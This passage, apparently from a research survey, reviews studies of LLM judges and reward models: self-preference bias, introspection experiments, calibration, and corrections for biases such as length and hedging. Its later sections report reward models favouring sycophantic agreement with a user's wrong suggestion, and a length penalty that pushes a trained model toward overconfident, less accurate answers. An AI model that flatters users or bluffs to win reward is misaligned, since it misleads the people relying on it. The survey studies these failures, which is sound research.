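where the bonus γ applies only to the judge's own answers. In their illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If the judge and a rival both write answers that people rate at 0.5, the judge gives itself 0.65 and the rival 0.40. But if people rate the judge's answer at 0.3 and the rival's at 0.6, the judge scores them 0.49 and 0.48 and looks impartial. The judge's scores alone can't reveal the bonus, which is the identification limit again with authorship in place of length.

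The team collected human ratings for 5,364 answers from nine models, all now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted and favoured answers from other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low.

### Vanity or incompetence

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even with a trusted answer key, researchers can mistake a judge's difficulty with a question for a bias toward its own answers. Choosing its own answer is a fault only when that answer is worse, so researchers look at questions the judge got wrong. But the judge also finds these questions hard, and it might vote for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

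The control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and leaves the competing answer unchanged. On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 54.1% probability of being better than the competing answer. Subtracting the probability it gave other models' wrong answers left 20.0 points, but this result rests on only 20 problems. For Llama 3.2 3B, the same subtraction reduced the figure from 30.6% to −5.1 points, so that model rated other models' wrong answers slightly higher than its own.

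Across 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the original findings remained statistically significant. But Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and some Qwen models showed more of it when they did.

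The control may remove too much. The models tested come mostly from a few families, and a wrong answer from a model in the judge's family may resemble the judge's own in style. Any preference for that style would then count as general confusion. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preferences in other models, which makes this a real possibility.

If the argument is right, the judge is still choosing wrong answers, but for a different reason, and that reason may make self-detection harder. A judge that can't solve a problem lacks the knowledge it would need to detect that its answer is wrong, like Kruger and Dunning's students who couldn't recognise better grammar. A developer can deal with a model's preference for its own answers by giving them to another judge, but when the first judge can't solve the problem, another judge helps only if it can.

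### Judges that prefer other models' answers

Not all newer models favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 100 tasks, most of them open-ended. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every answer, and two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders, and was counted as favouring itself only if it chose its own answer both times.

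The team subtracted a baseline from this rate. The baseline was how often the model consistently chose a designated answer when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of comparisons, 30.7 points above its baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, 22.9 points below its baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

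The baseline corrects for a judge's inconsistency but not for its general preferences for a style or length, although the paper claims that it does. It covers every pair of other models' answers, with each answer in turn as the designated one, so a consistent choice counts in one of every two cases, whatever the reason for it. The baseline is therefore in effect half the share of comparisons in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A model that likes bulleted lists and writes them would appear to favour itself even if it had no idea which answers were its own.

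The result also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini being right about which answers are equal in quality. If both overrated Claude's answers, Claude would be correct to prefer the other models' answers. On a sample chosen to be difficult, people who grouped answers by quality agreed with GPT-5 and Gemini 79.8% of the time about whether a pair was equal. That agreement is reasonable evidence that the two models' classifications are right on average, but it doesn't rule out an error that affects one model's answers more than others.

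### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Most of these methods require someone to think of a bias before testing for it. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, give that job to a second model, which they call the teacher. The search starts from a list of seven known biases and repeats these steps up to four times:

1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit a bias from the list, while trying to keep its substance the same.
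2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdicts. Where it chose the worse answer, it then has to explain its reasoning in more depth.
3. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes names for the biases behind the mistakes and merges any that overlap.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the wrong answers in a separate test set to exploit it. If the judge then makes more errors than it did on the original test set, the bias joins the list.

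The candidate biases that passed included preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source word for word. A judge's explanation of its mistake would be poor evidence alone, but it doesn't have to be true to be useful here. It only has to suggest a candidate, which can then be checked on a test set with correct answers.

The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges, which had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Rewriting answers to exploit these biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Errors rose most in mathematics, by 11.1 points, although the judges had originally done best there.

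The reported number of biases is probably too high. A candidate passes if it raises the error rate by any amount, so one with no real effect could pass by chance. A rewrite may also make a wrong answer more persuasive in ways unrelated to the bias it targets. Lai's team reports checks that rule out greater length and altered answers as the cause, but other causes remain possible.

They also used the method to build a harder benchmark, on which four of five leading models did no better than chance. Because the benchmark is designed to mislead judges, its error rates are weak evidence of how often judges go wrong on ordinary answers.

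The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, was larger than any of the seven judges it examined, four of which were also Qwen models. It could propose only biases it could detect in the judges' explanations. It might treat a preference it shared with a judge as good judgement and so never propose it as a possible bias, even though the labelled test set could have exposed it.

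## Experiments on whether models can report what drives their choices

A judge that never mentions a date in its reasons may still be able to report the date's influence if asked. Checking such a report requires knowing what drove the choice, and the surest way to know is to introduce the influence deliberately. Researchers have done this by training preferences into a model and by altering a model's internal activity while it answers.

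### Training in a preference and asking about it

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo and Thor shopping for a refrigerator. The options always differed on five attributes, and for each chooser the team drew five random weights between −100 and 100. A chooser's score for an option is

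score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the value of an attribute on a common scale and each w is its weight. The chooser takes the option with the higher score. To use just two attributes, suppose Macbeth has a weight of 80 on natural light and −60 on floor area. A large, dark condo with values of 0.3 for light and 0.9 for area scores 24 − 54 = −30. A small, brighter one with values of 0.5 and 0.2 scores 40 − 12 = 28, so he takes the small one.

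The experiment had four steps:

1. The team fine-tuned each model, meaning that they trained it further, on 50 choices by each chooser. The examples showed the options and the choice but never the weights.
2. The model made 50 new choices for each chooser. Logistic regression, the calculation that also fits a reward model to preferences, estimated the weights that the model was actually using.
3. In a fresh conversation, with no record of its choices, the model saw two options and stated how heavily it was weighing each attribute, without giving a decision. It did this ten times for each chooser, and the team averaged the answers.
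4. The team correlated the stated weights with the weights in use.

The models had learned to choose as intended, since the weights in use had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned ones. Their reports were less accurate but far from random:

| Correlation of stated weights with the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
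| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the control. Macbeth was as likely to dislike natural light as to like it, so a model could not infer his weights from general knowledge about condo buyers. The original models had only that knowledge, and their answers were almost unrelated to his weights.

The reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights at a correlation of 0.54, and about 55% at 0.74. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best result for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

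For the third row, the team trained each model on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested it on the other half. Some of the improvement may come from learning what correct answers tend to look like, for example that negative weights are common. But the training also helped with 100 new choosers whose preferences had not been trained in, where the models had to use their own ideas of what, say, Jean Valjean would want in a cereal. For these choosers, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is the closest in the experiment to a judge's bias, which is also not trained in from a known list of weights. Common sense can also help most here, because a model can use the same ideas about Valjean to choose his cereal and to describe his taste.

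### Where the reports come from

Fine-tuning a model to choose in a certain way might also have given it a separate disposition to describe that way of choosing, so the team doesn't claim that the models introspected. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeats the experiment on Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public, to find out whether a report and a choice have a common cause inside the model.

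They first found that a model can develop a preference long before it can report it accurately. In an early saved version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the weights the model used correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but the weights it stated correlated at only 0.25 with those it used. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The team never trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but none showed this later improvement in reporting when the team trained all their layers. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative correlations, which the team can't explain.

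The difference seems to depend partly on where a model stores the preference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and removing the trained changes a few layers at a time showed that the later version held the preference five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the information has to be available early enough for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which reported badly when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, so that the preference had to be stored there, its reports became markedly more accurate.

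To look for a common cause, they trained 64 small add-ons, each holding the preferences of a single new character. The half built on the early version reported badly, and the half built on the later version reported well. The team estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the good reporters and 0.08 for the bad ones, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means unrelated patterns. The team also ranked the parts by their importance for one task, then tested the add-on at the other task with only the top few switched on. Good reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than bad ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

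This is evidence that accurate reports can draw on the same stored information as the choices, rather than being guessed from general knowledge. It doesn't apply to every accurate report, because similarity varied so much among the good reporters that some scored no higher than the bad ones. These may be what the paper calls correct confabulators, which reach the right answer by a separate route. The two groups also come from different versions of the model, so other effects of longer training could have contributed to the gap.

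It is also only a modest kind of self-knowledge when a model's choices and its reports draw on the same stored information. The models always answered on behalf of a character. Someone who remembers that Macbeth hates large condos can use that memory both to choose for him and to describe his taste, without observing anything about their own decision. When a judge prefers long answers, there is no character whose tastes it could recall to report that preference.

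### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The state must influence the description internally, not just through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, though Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments can test this last condition only indirectly.

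Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by planting concepts in Claude models. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. To get a pattern that represents dust, for example, Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added such patterns to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

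Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. A trial counted as a success if the model detected the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. None of the production models falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did so often, and models without assistant training did no better than their false-alarm rates would predict.

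These rates make a positive report far more informative than a denial. Suppose a concept is present half the time, and a model reports it in 20% of those cases and never otherwise. A report would then make it certain that the concept is present, but a denial would lower the probability only from 50% to about 44%. If a judge reported its own biases at similar rates, an engineer should investigate every report and treat the lack of one as only weak evidence that a bias is absent.

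Some denials were wrong. After an injection of the concept "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing, but the concept had shaped its denial, which included the sentence "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

The prompt in these trials explained that someone might inject a thought. When Lindsey instead asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 answers in 50 showed any sign that the model had recognised the injected concept. Similarly, when Opus 4.6 checked its own verdicts, it corrected few errors caused by length bias unless someone named the bias.

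All the Claude models in these tests are at least a year old, so the rate for current models can't be inferred from the 20% figure. A more lasting problem is that an injected concept disrupts otherwise normal processing, whereas a bias from training is part of normal processing. A model that could detect every injected concept might still find nothing unusual in how it scores long answers.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour across 25 models

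The experiments with planted concepts and invented shoppers were artificial. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead tested whether models' general descriptions of themselves match how they behave. Earlier comparisons had used human personality tests, whose questions may be the wrong ones for models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five stable traits.

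Each model also answered 20 ordinary requests five times. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 of these answers, and a panel of three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated all 2,500. No judge rated models from its own developer. The correlations across the 25 models were:

| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
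| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges broadly agreed about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched either. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average. Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain the mismatch between those ratings and the models' self-descriptions, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55 on every trait.

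Verbosity, the trait closest to length bias, was the one the models described most accurately, but the correlation of 0.40 is uncertain (95% interval −0.18 to 0.70). The models' descriptions of themselves as verbose correlated only weakly with how many words they wrote (0.12).

Responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, is the trait on which self-reports agreed with judges' ratings but not with people's. If this is confirmed, developers who check a model's self-description against a judge might wrongly take agreement as proof that the description is accurate. Perhaps assistants have learned a shared idea of good assistance that shapes both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. But the evidence for this shared distortion is thin. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, and across five independent traits at least one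 difference that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time. On verbosity and boldness, self-reports were closer to people's ratings than to the judges'.

These results may be compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, because the two studies asked different questions. Plunkett and colleagues had models consider two particular options and state weights for five listed attributes. Contreras asked about general tendencies, without giving a task, and compared models with each other. A model might accurately report that it weighs length heavily in a given comparison but be unable to say whether it is wordier than its competitors, just as people judge their rank poorly even when they know how they did on a test. The question format also matters. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the resulting order of the models was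 unrelated to the first one.

### A direction for bias inside a judge

Engineers can look for bias in a judge's activations instead of asking the judge about it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, did this with three open models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. They took 4,500 answers, which the judge scored from 1 to 10, and made copies that each contained one of seven kinds of cue that shouldn't affect the score. Some copies included a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful, and others were terser or wordier.

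Llama's average score was 5.84 for the original answers, 5.24 for the terser ones and 6.00 for the wordier ones. The note about bad reviews lowered the average to 4.28. Oddly, a note that most reviewers had liked the answer also lowered it, to 5.38.

The team found the direction of a bias in three steps:

1. They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the judge's score by at least two points in the expected direction.
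2. For each pair, they subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the altered copy.
3. They summarised these differences as a single direction, for instance by taking their median. As a check, they also trained classifiers to separate original answers from strongly affected copies, which gave a related but not identical direction.

They then intervened on the judge by changing its activations at one layer:

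new activations = old activations + α × bias direction,

where α sets the strength. With the direction for bad reviews, this shifted the scores of unaltered answers by about 3.4 points, as if the note had been there. A random direction of the same size shifted them by 0.3, and directions for other biases by 1.4 on average. The seven biases therefore overlap in part, so a direction found for one might give some warning of another that nobody has listed, although the team didn't test this.

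Subtracting the direction from answers with the note closed 61% of the gap between the distorted and original score distributions, or 51% on examples not used to find the direction. Asking a language model to rewrite the answers without the note closed 9%. But the corrected scores had a rank correlation of only 0.67 with the original ones, so correcting the distribution didn't restore every individual score.

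Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict which altered answers would lose at least one point. On three benchmarks kept out of training, the predictor reached an AUC of 0.82, where AUC is the probability of ranking a random answer that lost points above a random one that didn't. Guessing would give 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63, though it had no training on the task. A predictor trained on general features of the activations, without the bias directions, is a better comparison. It reached 0.84 on the full test set, against 0.85 for the bias directions, so much of the useful signal isn't specific to them.

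A judge's activations thus contain information about when its score is about to be distorted, but the judge gives the distorted score anyway. The judge resembles the patients who deny a paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. A reward model can't describe itself, but it also has activations, so an engineer could in principle look for such information there.

The method needs no human labels saying which answers are good, but it does need another kind of labelled pair, because somebody has to choose a cue, insert it, and know that it doesn't affect quality. This makes it a perturbation test that measures the result inside the judge. The paper describes an earlier method, SteerFair, that finds directions from unlabelled examples. Its designers also had to suspect a bias first, because they built those examples around simple rules, such as a link between an option's position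 and its correctness.

The assumption that the cue is irrelevant may also be wrong. People rated the altered answers as equal in quality to the originals, but they saw both versions together and could tell that a note about reviewers had changed nothing in the answer. The judge saw only one version. A careful person who saw only one might also treat bad reviews as evidence of a flaw, so part of the drop in score may be reasonable.

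### A true report of a mistaken weight

That doubt also applies to self-reports. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points for every extra 100 words and reports this when asked. If 100 more words in a set of answers add 0.3 points of real quality beyond what the judge credits for other reasons, its weight is exactly right. If they add nothing, the weight is 0.3 too high, and if they are padding that lowers quality by 0.2 points, it is 0.5 too high. The judge's parameters and report are the same in all three cases, so even a perfectly accurate report of the weight would not show which case applies. The size of the error also depends on what length is worth in the answers.

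The fine-tuning experiments can't show this difference because their weights were assigned at random, and a random preference, such as Macbeth's dislike of large condos, can't be a mistake. They tested only whether a model can state a weight.

To recognise that it weights a factor wrongly, a judge needs to know both the weight it gives that factor and the weight it should give. It may learn the correct weight in training and still not know its own. Opus 4.6, for example, knew that Wakefield's research was fraudulent but didn't recognise that the citation had swayed its verdict. Conversely, a judge that learned from labellers who overvalued length could accurately report how much weight it gives length and defend that weight, because it learned both the weight and the defence from the same labels.

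Trusted human labels can supply the missing information about how much length should count. A perturbation test would usually measure the weight of a feature an engineer already suspects better than a model's report with a correlation of 0.74. Reports would be more useful for features nobody has thought of, but in the experiments on trained preferences, the prompt always listed the attributes to report on.

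## Measurements of how well reward models know their own uncertainty

A reward model returns only numbers, with no explanation of what drove a score. Its scores imply preference probabilities, and engineers can also build it to output an estimate of its own uncertainty. Researchers can check these numbers against labels.

A reward model may give a preference probability of 0.5 because people are evenly split between the two answers or because its training data contained nothing like them. An uncertainty estimate helps separate these cases by putting a range around each score. Suppose answers A and B score 2 and 1, and each score could be off by 0.3. A's lead is then between 0.4 and 1.6, which puts its chance of being preferred between 0.60 and 0.83. If each score could be off by 0.8, the lead is between −0.6 and 2.6, and the chance is between 0.35 and 0.93. The ranges of the two scores now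 overlap, so the model's preference for A is unreliable.

### How engineers estimate uncertainty

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starting points and measure the spread of their scores. To reduce computation, the ensemble members often share one language model and differ only in a small output network or a small set of added parameters.

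Only differences between scores matter, so two members of an ensemble can agree completely even though one scores every answer 10 points higher than the other. The standard deviation between their scores would still be about 7. Engineers therefore train each member to keep its scores centred on zero, a step that *RewardUQ* describes as often overlooked.

Dropout gets a similar spread of scores from a single model by scoring the answer repeatedly, each time with a different random part of the model's final activations switched off.

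A Bayesian last layer calculates the uncertainty directly. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Many sets of weights fit the training comparisons almost equally well, and the uncertainty reflects how much the score varies among them. With a single feature z, such as length, the version that *RewardUQ* tested reduces to

uncertainty = |z| / √(λ + Σd²),

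where d is the difference in that feature between the two answers in a training comparison, the sum runs over all comparisons, and λ is a constant set in advance. If λ is 1 and every comparison has a difference of one step, 99 comparisons give an uncertainty of 0.1 per step and 9,999 give 0.01.

*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble, dropout, and a Bayesian last layer on a public set of answer pairs with known preferences. Its ranking score rewards confident correct choices and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but lost to an ensemble after training on one of the three datasets. The size of the language model and its earlier training mattered more than the method. Methods that left the language model unchanged did better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

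For the two models examined in detail, all the methods had calibration errors below 0.1, and their ranges were wrong by less than 0.01 on average. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it penalises a range only when the observed preference rate falls outside it. A model that always gave the range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

### Why a confident model can still be biased

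The formula for the Bayesian layer doesn't depend on which answer the labellers chose, because it uses a squared difference, which is the same either way. Reversing every label in the training data would reverse all the model's preferences but leave its uncertainty unchanged. The uncertainty estimate therefore can't show that the labellers overvalued length.

Other methods have a related problem. Suppose labellers choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits this with a length bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The standard error of the bonus is about 0.22 after 100 such comparisons and about 0.02 after 10,000. More data reduces the model's uncertainty about the bonus but not the bonus itself. The members of an ensemble would all learn the bonus and hardly disagree, so they would share the error as the members of a panel do.

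*RewardUQ* defines the uncertainty it measures as the kind that comes from limited human feedback. Such an estimate can be used to flag answers unlike anything in the training data, but it will be low for a rule the model learned from thousands of skewed comparisons, just as it would be for a correct rule.

### Overestimates at each step of a solution

Calibration studies compare a model's probabilities with outcomes, so they can catch errors that the model's own uncertainty estimate misses. One such study concerns process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Developers often treat each score as the probability that a model continuing from that step will reach the right answer.

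Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this reading on six language models that solve mathematics problems. They stopped each solution after every step, had the solver write several new continuations, and counted how many reached the right answer. They compared that share with the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. MATH500 resembles the problems it trained on, while AIME is a harder competition:

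| Solver | MATH500 solved | Calibration error | AIME solved | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 0.24 | 2.7% | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9.3% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 67% | 0.13 | 7.8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14.1% | 0.51 |

Overestimation made up at least 96% of the squared error for every solver on AIME, and between 71% and 92% on MATH500.

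Park and colleagues conclude that the overestimate is larger on unfamiliar problems and for weaker solvers. The table supports the first claim for five of the six solvers. The second broadly holds on MATH500, but on AIME the strongest solver has the largest error and the weakest has the smallest. When the error is instead measured by weighting every confidence band equally, regardless of how many scores fall into it, the weakest solver has the largest error on AIME too.

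One cause of the error is that a process reward model is given the problem and the steps so far, but not which model will continue the solution. If a half-finished solution has a 0.8 chance of success with a strong solver and 0.2 with a weak one, any single score is wrong by at least 0.3 for one of them. Further analysis of the solution can't correct this.

The team corrected the scores using attempts at 500 questions from the MATH training set. Checking the continuations required a known final answer for each question but no hand-labelled steps. The team then retrained only the output layer to predict low, middle and high estimates of the chance of success. Errors on AIME fell below 0.10 for all six solvers, although the correction used no AIME questions. Simpler methods that adjust all scores by one rule usually failed on AIME.

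Part of this improvement is easy to achieve. The error for Llama 3.2 1B on AIME fell from 0.24 to 0.004, but this model almost never solves an AIME question, so scoring every step close to zero would do about as well.

When developers use the scores to decide how many attempts a solver makes, overestimates lead to too few attempts. For a 99% chance of at least one correct answer, a solver with success probability p needs about ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p) attempts, which is 2 if p is 0.9 and 21 if p is 0.2. Under this rule, Llama 3.2 1B made about one attempt per MATH500 question with the uncorrected scores and got 23% right. With the corrected scores, it made about 41 attempts per question on average and got 46% right, close to the 48% it got with a fixed 64 attempts.

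### Whether calibration survives a change of model

A correction fitted on some models' answers may fail on another model's answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested this with a judge built from a 27-billion-parameter language model with an extra output layer. Instead of text, the judge outputs an estimated probability that a solution's final answer is correct, and it does not see the answer key.

They correct its probabilities in two steps. First they ask the question with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and average the results. Like the order swaps described earlier, this removes position bias without labels. But averaging can't correct a judge that says 0.8 in both orders when only 60% of such solutions are right. The second step therefore fits two parameters, a and b, to labelled answers:

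corrected probability = σ(a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b).

With the fitted values of 1.036 and −0.556, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85, 0.7 becomes 0.58 and 0.5 becomes 0.36. The paper's summary mentions about a hundred labels, and its benchmark tests suggest that this is nearly enough, but the fit used in training had 1,024 labels, which came from mathematics answers by four older models.

Agnihotri and Kapoor then froze both parameters and used the judge to train Qwen3-1.7B, a model whose answers they had not used in the fit. They checked the 25,600 answers produced in training against an answer key that the judge had no access to. The calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.048 on the answers used for the fit. The judge was slightly underconfident, and its average probability was 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate throughout. These results reasonably support the claim that calibration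 survives this change of model.

When they trained the same model only on problems it mostly failed, the judge went from cautious to overconfident. Its average probability was 0.28, while the true success rate was 0.17. No single value of b could correct both runs, because the earlier run needed higher probabilities and this one needed lower ones.

A shift in the base rate could produce this pattern. In the labelled set, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose answers with a corrected probability of 0.5 are right half the time in that set. If their features are equally strong evidence of correctness in a set where only 17% of answers are correct, such answers would be right about 27% of the time there. The judge receives one answer at a time, with nothing to indicate which set it came from.

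The correction also transferred poorly to code. Of the code answers that the uncorrected judge scored above 0.9, only 74% were right, compared with 87% to 94% in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following. According to the paper, this is because a judge that reads code without running it can't identify which unusual input will make the code fail. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled code answers reduced the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090.

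These results come from one training run per condition, with one small model, and the company that built the judge also tested it. In every case, the change in calibration was visible only when the judge's probabilities were checked against the answer key, not from the probabilities alone.

### Biases in five reward models

An average success rate can also hide errors that depend on a feature such as length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in one older reward model and four recent ones, including the leader of a public ranking.

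The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and a wrong answer. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or verbose. The older model favoured verbose answers. Several of the newer models penalised them, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have created the opposite bias.

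All five models also penalized hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model rated a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. The team also found position bias in all five.

To test for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, they kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest. When they added a wrong suggestion from the user, the models favored that suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also varied slightly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model's writing.

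### Which biases yielded to a linear correction

Fein's team tried to remove each bias from the activations just before the final score. They found a bias direction much as the researchers behind *Inside the Unfair Judge* did, for hedging by comparing the same answers with and without a hedge. They scaled this direction p to length 1 and removed the part of the activations h that points along it:

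new activations = h − (p · h)p.

This reduced length bias and hedging bias in all five models, and position bias in three. In the older model, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on that benchmark went from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction.

After the hedging correction, every model scored unhedged statements higher on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged statements higher on questions it had ranked incorrectly. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about whether the model's ranking is reliable, which the bias against hedging had hidden. A simpler explanation is that the activations reflect how hard a question is, which would still be useful as a warning.

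Using that information is harder. The researchers added the label "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model preferred and whether its choice was correct. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. In the second model, a half-strength correction left the correlation at 0.35. To choose the strength, an engineer needs to know which answers are correct.

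The team classed both sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style as resistant to correction. Removing the sycophancy direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A user's suggestion is often good evidence, and the models seem to represent useful and excessive agreement together.

The researchers themselves identified these features as biases and, for each one, built pairs of answers that differed in it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, likewise chose five features in advance: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the question. They found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with each feature and fixed them at their median values. They used 500 labelled pairs to decide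 how many neurons to fix.

The correction raised one reward model's accuracy only from 77.9% to 78.0% on pairs where the shorter answer was better. A simple length penalty raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.5% on pairs where the longer answer was better.

### Removing one bias and strengthening another

A correction that works on its target can still cause harm elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three researchers with Fein's team, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the recent reward models. The researchers subtracted a penalty for each token, the short unit of text that a language model writes, and repeated the training four times at each strength:

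| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Training without the penalty left the last three measures unchanged, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't clearly change.

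The paper's explanation is that a penalty for length also discourages hedging, and reward models already favour confident wording. At the strongest setting, a ten-token hedge lowered an answer's score by 0.8 points, enough to turn an even match into a 69% preference for the answer without the hedge. The experiment doesn't show that greater confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers might also have caused it by leaving less room to work out the facts.

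Length may be linked to other biases too. Among 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Penalising length could therefore favour flattery in some settings, although it didn't clearly do so in the training experiment.

*Reward Bias Substitution* also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the model in training tends to write. Suppose a reward model adds bonuses for length and confidence to true quality, and an engineer removes the length bonus exactly:

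| Model in training | Possible answer | True quality | Length bonus | Confidence bonus | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Padded | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| First | Plain | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | Long and careful | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Second | Short bluff | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The correction leads the first model to replace its padded answer with a better one, but it leads the second to replace its careful answer with a bluff. The corrected reward model is the same in both cases, so it would get the same result on any fixed test set.

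The remedy is to examine the answers that the corrected reward model selects, or that training with it produces, and to measure their quality and other features such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published methods surveyed in the paper came with all of this evidence. Even a full check covers only the features that people have listed.

### Letting the scores suggest the biases

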